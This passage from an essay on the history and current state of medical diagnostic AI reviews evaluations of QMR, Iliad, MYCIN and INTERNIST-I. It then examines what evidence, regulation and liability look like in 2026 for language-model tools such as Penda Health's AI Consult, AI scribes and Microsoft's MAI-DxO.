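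The Pittsburgh group took a step in this direction with a consultation service that used QMR. In 1989, Richard Bankowitz, Miller and colleagues published a prospective evaluation of the prototype, following cases as they arose instead of selecting old ones. They also studied whether the service changed how junior doctors approached diagnosis. This was closer to practice than testing INTERNIST-I on published cases. But a consultation service relieves ward physicians of much of the work of running the program, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if they all ran QMR themselves.

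The largest comparison of programs by themselves appeared in 1994. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on actual patients, and the researchers entered the summaries into the commercial programs QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the program. No program came first on every measure.

On average, the experts considered only 19 to 37% of a program's suggestions relevant, and each program missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered. The comparison could not show whether a physician would pick out those two from the rest of the list.

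Results also depended on when someone consulted the program. At a teaching hospital in Calgary, two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it used it on 154 cases, entering only the information available when the patient was first referred. The correct diagnosis was among the top five in 40% of cases for one physician and 36% for the other. In an earlier study of 27 published cases, with all the final test results entered, the figure was 93%. The studies used different cases, so timing may not explain the whole gap. But physicians want help before the decisive results come back, when QMR did worse.

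In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein, Wolf and colleagues (1999) finally had physicians use the programs themselves. They recruited 216 people, with equal numbers of faculty members, senior residents and final-year medical students, from three university medical centres that had not helped to develop the programs. After training, each person diagnosed nine difficult cases, first unaided and then with either QMR or Iliad. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere on the person's list.

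One participant's data were lost, which left 1,935 attempts. The table follows from the published totals.

| | Correct with the program | Not correct with the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct unaided** | 647 | 117 | 764 (39.5%) |
| **Not correct unaided** | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| **Total** | 879 (45.4%) | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The programs helped people find the right diagnosis in 232 attempts and led them to drop it in 117. The net gain was 5.9 percentage points, and students benefited most. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial with simulated patients, reports that accuracy among the 144 qualified physicians in the earlier study rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. QMR had about twice the effect of Iliad on a broader score of diagnostic quality.

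Even this modest gain may be an overestimate. Participants saw each case twice, and no control group reconsidered the cases without a program, so a second look could explain part of the improvement. They had also received training and had no other patients waiting. A busy internist who bought QMR for difficult cases could therefore expect it to supply a missing diagnosis now and then. It would also take some time and occasionally mislead, and few internists seem to have wanted such a program.

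None of these studies measured whether patients did better. By 1992 researchers were setting up a randomised hospital trial of QMR to compare length of stay, tests ordered and charges. Miller's history, which has a long bibliography of work on the program, lists no results from the trial.

### Lawsuits and regulators

A common explanation for MYCIN's failure to reach clinical use is that hospitals and physicians feared lawsuits. The law was unclear. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked what legal status medical advice programs had, who should use them, and how a regulator or patient could tell whether they were safe. They found few if any definitive answers.

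Legal responsibility for harm from a diagnostic program depended largely on whether courts applied negligence law or strict product liability. In a negligence case, an injured patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, it can be enough to show that a defective product caused the injury, however careful its maker was. American courts in the 1980s had almost no experience of cases involving diagnostic programs. They seemed likely to treat a program as a tool the physician used, and so to apply the ordinary rules of malpractice. A physician who followed a program's bad advice would then have had to defend the decision like any other.

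The threat of a lawsuit could also push physicians to use computers. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989) warned in *Computers in medicine* that a physician might be liable for failing to use an available technology that reduced the risk to the patient, even if few colleagues had adopted it.

Regulation came too late to affect MYCIN. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, issued draft guidance on computer products in 1987, nine years after work on MYCIN had stopped. According to Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996), a 1989 FDA policy exempted software-driven devices that allowed "competent human intervention" before they affected a patient. MYCIN would probably have been exempt, because a physician could read its recommendation and ignore it, whereas the software in a pacemaker acts on the heart directly. But in December 1995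 the agency was still working out its approach and had two public meetings planned for the following year, according to John Sotos's *FDA & medical software*, a post to a mailing list on AI in medicine.

The Stanford group's main account of why it abandoned MYCIN does not mention lawsuits. *Major Lessons from This Work* raises legal liability only to argue that prescribing a drug without understanding why may be negligent, so physicians need explanations, which MYCIN could already give.

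Fear of lawsuits cannot have stopped MYCIN if its builders gave up for other reasons before anyone had to face the question of legal responsibility. The program never reached a hospital's lawyers, who might well have objected, so the law could still have been an obstacle. Companies sold later programs, including QMR, Iliad, DXplain and Meditel, while the law was still unsettled, so fear of lawsuits did not keep those off the market.

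## Which of these barriers still hold for medical AI in 2026

By 2026 most American physicians used some form of AI at work, although few used it to help make diagnoses. Much of this AI consists of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text instead of following rules written by specialists. These models have lowered some of the old barriers much more than others.

| Barrier | 1970s and 1980s | 2026 |
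|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Physicians answered dozens of typed questions | Much lower where software can read the notes |
| Fit with the working day | Separate program at a separate terminal | Lower, but each clinic still has to adapt the software |
| Upkeep | Specialists revised the knowledge by hand | Much cheaper, but test results soon go out of date |
| Proof that patients benefit | Missing | Still missing for diagnostic and treatment advice in primary care |
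| Legal responsibility | Unclear | Still unclear |

### Data entry after electronic records

In *The End of Human Doctors*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner wrote that software could already search electronic health records for the data it needed, yet almost none of MYCIN's successors were in use. The blog Interweave Consulting quoted the passage in 2017. This suggests that having to type in patient data was not the only barrier that kept MYCIN off the wards. Oakden-Rayner thought MYCIN had automated the wrong part of the job. A doctor who sees a patient with a cough spends time on questions, an examination and tests, and then chooses an antibiotic in seconds, so a program that takes over the choice saves almost no time.

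Electronic records were clearly not enough, but they were a poor test of the data-entry explanation because much of a record is free text, which rule-based programs could search for keywords but not reliably interpret. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that rule-based tools built into records in poorer countries still required a lot of data entry. Oakden-Rayner's argument also concerns how long a decision takes, whereas MYCIN was meant to improve the decision, and a doctor who chooses an antibiotic quickly can still choose the wrong one.

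Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has tried both kinds of program. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its records in 2019 and 2020. Within 12 months, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though Penda was also working to improve care in other ways. The decision trees covered only a narrow part of what its clinicians saw each day.

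In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool that sent clinicians' notes to a language model and returned its comments. Clinicians had to click a button to get the comments. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, automatically checked the notes whenever the clinician moved on from an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. A green mark meant no concerns, a yellow one offered optional advice, and the clinician had to read a red alert before continuing. This is close to the critiquing model the Stanford group tried with ONCOCIN. The 2025 version took its data from the notes clinicians were already typing.

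Fitting the tool into a visit still took many rounds of testing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda preferred a fast model to slower ones that reasoned better, because clinicians needed the advice before they made up their minds.

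### What physicians use AI for

AI scribes reduce typing more directly. They record the conversation between physician and patient and draft a note for the physician to check. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Physicians given Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily have been chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits and reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

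A larger, nonrandomized study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same five US institutions. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports a saving of 16 minutes of documentation a day, or 10%, which leaves well over two hours. Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved about three times as much time, but only 32% of users used one that often.

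The American Medical Association (AMA) reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The survey had 1,692 respondents, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, and taking part was voluntary, so physicians interested in AI may be over-represented. TechTarget gave a lower figure for the same survey, 72% of 2,051 physicians, which is still a large rise from 2023.

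The same survey asked what physicians used AI for. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, lists the answers:

| Task | Physicians who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 28% |
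| Draft replies to patients' messages | 19% |
| Translation | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 17% |

Oakden-Rayner's argument fits these figures quite well. Physicians mostly use AI for reading and writing, which take up much of their day. They use it least for help with diagnosis, which INTERNIST-I was built to give.

### Upkeep without hand-written rules

A language model learns medicine from text, so nobody has to write a profile of each disease. Its developer can update it by training it further or replacing it with a new model. Between updates, software can search the current literature and give the model relevant passages, a method called retrieval. In 2025, for example, the publisher of the medical journal *JAMA* agreed to let OpenEvidence, an AI tool for physicians, use the full text of its journals. O'Reilly reports OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily.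 That seems high, since only 39% of physicians in the AMA survey used any AI to summarise research.

Healthcare providers still have to do some of the upkeep themselves. Penda wrote a summary of clinical guidelines into the instructions that AI Consult sends to the model, along with examples of what should trigger each colour of alert. Someone has to revise these when the guidelines change, but that is much less work than writing INTERNIST-I's disease profiles by hand. The model cost about four US cents per patient to run.

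The newer problem is that a model may be superseded before anyone has finished testing it. A randomised trial of AI Consult enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the results came out a year later. The trial used GPT-4o, which was already behind OpenAI's best model at the time of the trial. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

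Penda designed AI Consult to make switching to a better model easy. But a new model might give more red alerts or make different mistakes, which the trial of the old model would not show. A clinic can keep the tested model or switch to one that is probably better but untested on its patients. MYCIN's users would have faced the opposite problem, because its test results still applied after its drug advice had gone out of date.

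### New scores on INTERNIST-I's test

Gaps in a program's knowledge base no longer limit which cases it can attempt. Researchers still test diagnostic programs on the *New England Journal of Medicine* case records, which the Pittsburgh group used to test INTERNIST-I. The group had to leave out 23 of 42 cases because the program's knowledge base lacked a diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) left out 23 of 326, and only because those cases were mainly about managing a patient's illness.

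*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. The Microsoft team turned 304 cases into exercises that began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system then had to ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. One language model with the full case file supplied the answers, and another judged the diagnosis. The team also built MAI-DxO, which has one model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as challenging the leading diagnosis or vetoing expensive tests.

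| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, a later OpenAI model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases. The AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set, so the difference in cases did not favour the AI. Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

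The gap between AI and physicians is still a misleading guide to ordinary practice. The 21 physicians were all generalists who had to work without reference material or colleagues. In the 1982 test of INTERNIST-I, the hospital's clinicians found 65% of the diagnoses and the invited experts found 81%. Those doctors had different cases and received the facts without having to ask, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a hospital with specialists would do far better than 20%.

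The cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in healthy people. They acknowledge that the results do not show that the system works in real care.

### Trials with real patients

Penda's clinics provide some of the best evidence on that question. Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had AI Consult with those who did not. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

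Agweyu and colleagues then ran the randomised trial, assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that had not cleared up. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

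The trial did not show that patients did better with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that any benefit was probably modest, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure, so 13 fewer would be a large improvement.

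The tool improved what clinicians wrote. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. But they were judging the notes, which the tool comments on, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in how clinicians treated high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. The tool also did not change how often they prescribed antibiotics for fever, the kind of decision MYCIN was meant to improve.

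Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The experts rated 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. The 1999 study of QMR and Iliad had already shown that good suggestions do not always change a physician's mind, and this is still true even though the suggestions have improved.

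Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a small benefit, according to Michigan Public. That is 14 times as many as the Kenyan trial enrolled. Researchers can measure the quality of notes with far fewer patients, but *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) says that the outcomes easiest to attribute to a language model tend to matter less clinically than outcomes such as death. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the Kenyan trial, called its findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

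### Rules and responsibility

American law is clearer than it was in the 1980s about which programs need regulating. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians advice, alerts or reminders about a patient, from medical device rules. To be exempt, the software must meet four criteria. For example, it must not analyse medical images or signals, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must also let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not primarily rely on the software.

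The FDA relaxed its reading of the law in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, on FDA Law Blog, notes that this wording is gone. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate."

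MYCIN could show physicians the rules behind its advice, so it would probably pass the test of independent review. The single-recommendation policy might not cover it, because the specialists who rated its prescriptions often disagreed about which treatments were acceptable. Language models can also give reasons for their advice, but those reasons may not be what produced it, so clinicians have to check the advice against guidelines or the literature.

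The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

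These rules determine what a developer has to do before selling a product, but not who pays when bad advice harms a patient. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best able to evaluate them. Physicians in the AMA survey ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would make them trust and adopt AI. Most of them already use it, so legal uncertainty has not kept AI out of their work, but it may have steered them towards tasks such as drafting notes, which are easier to check than a diagnosis.

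### Two readings of the history

Nori and colleagues argue that the main obstacle for the early diagnostic systems was technical, because experts had to supply detailed data on how findings relate to diseases. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. This explanation fits INTERNIST-I better than MYCIN, which had enough knowledge to match specialists on meningitis but was still never used on a ward.

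Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to limit its effects on society. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs. Their argument is about AI in general, and applying it to clinical use requires evidence from clinics.

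Penda's experience partly supports both views. Moving from decision trees to a language model let its software comment on a far wider range of cases, so the technology mattered. Penda later replaced the button with automatic checks, which changed how the tool fitted into a visit. The tool's effect also grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. But this account comes from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the tool's success.

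Proving that patients benefit remains difficult even with better technology and better organisation. Penda had a capable model and a tool that clinicians used during ordinary visits, but the randomised trial was still inconclusive about whether patients were better off.

MYCIN did well in tests but had no users. AI scribes and research summaries now have many users, but the scribe trials mainly measured physicians' time and well-being, not patients' health. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians called proof of safety and efficacy critical to wider adoption, although 81% were already using AI. Patients have also started using AI without good evidence that it works. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet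 search. Diagnosis by physicians is still closer to MYCIN's situation, since AI scores very high on written cases but only 17% of physicians use it to help them diagnose.
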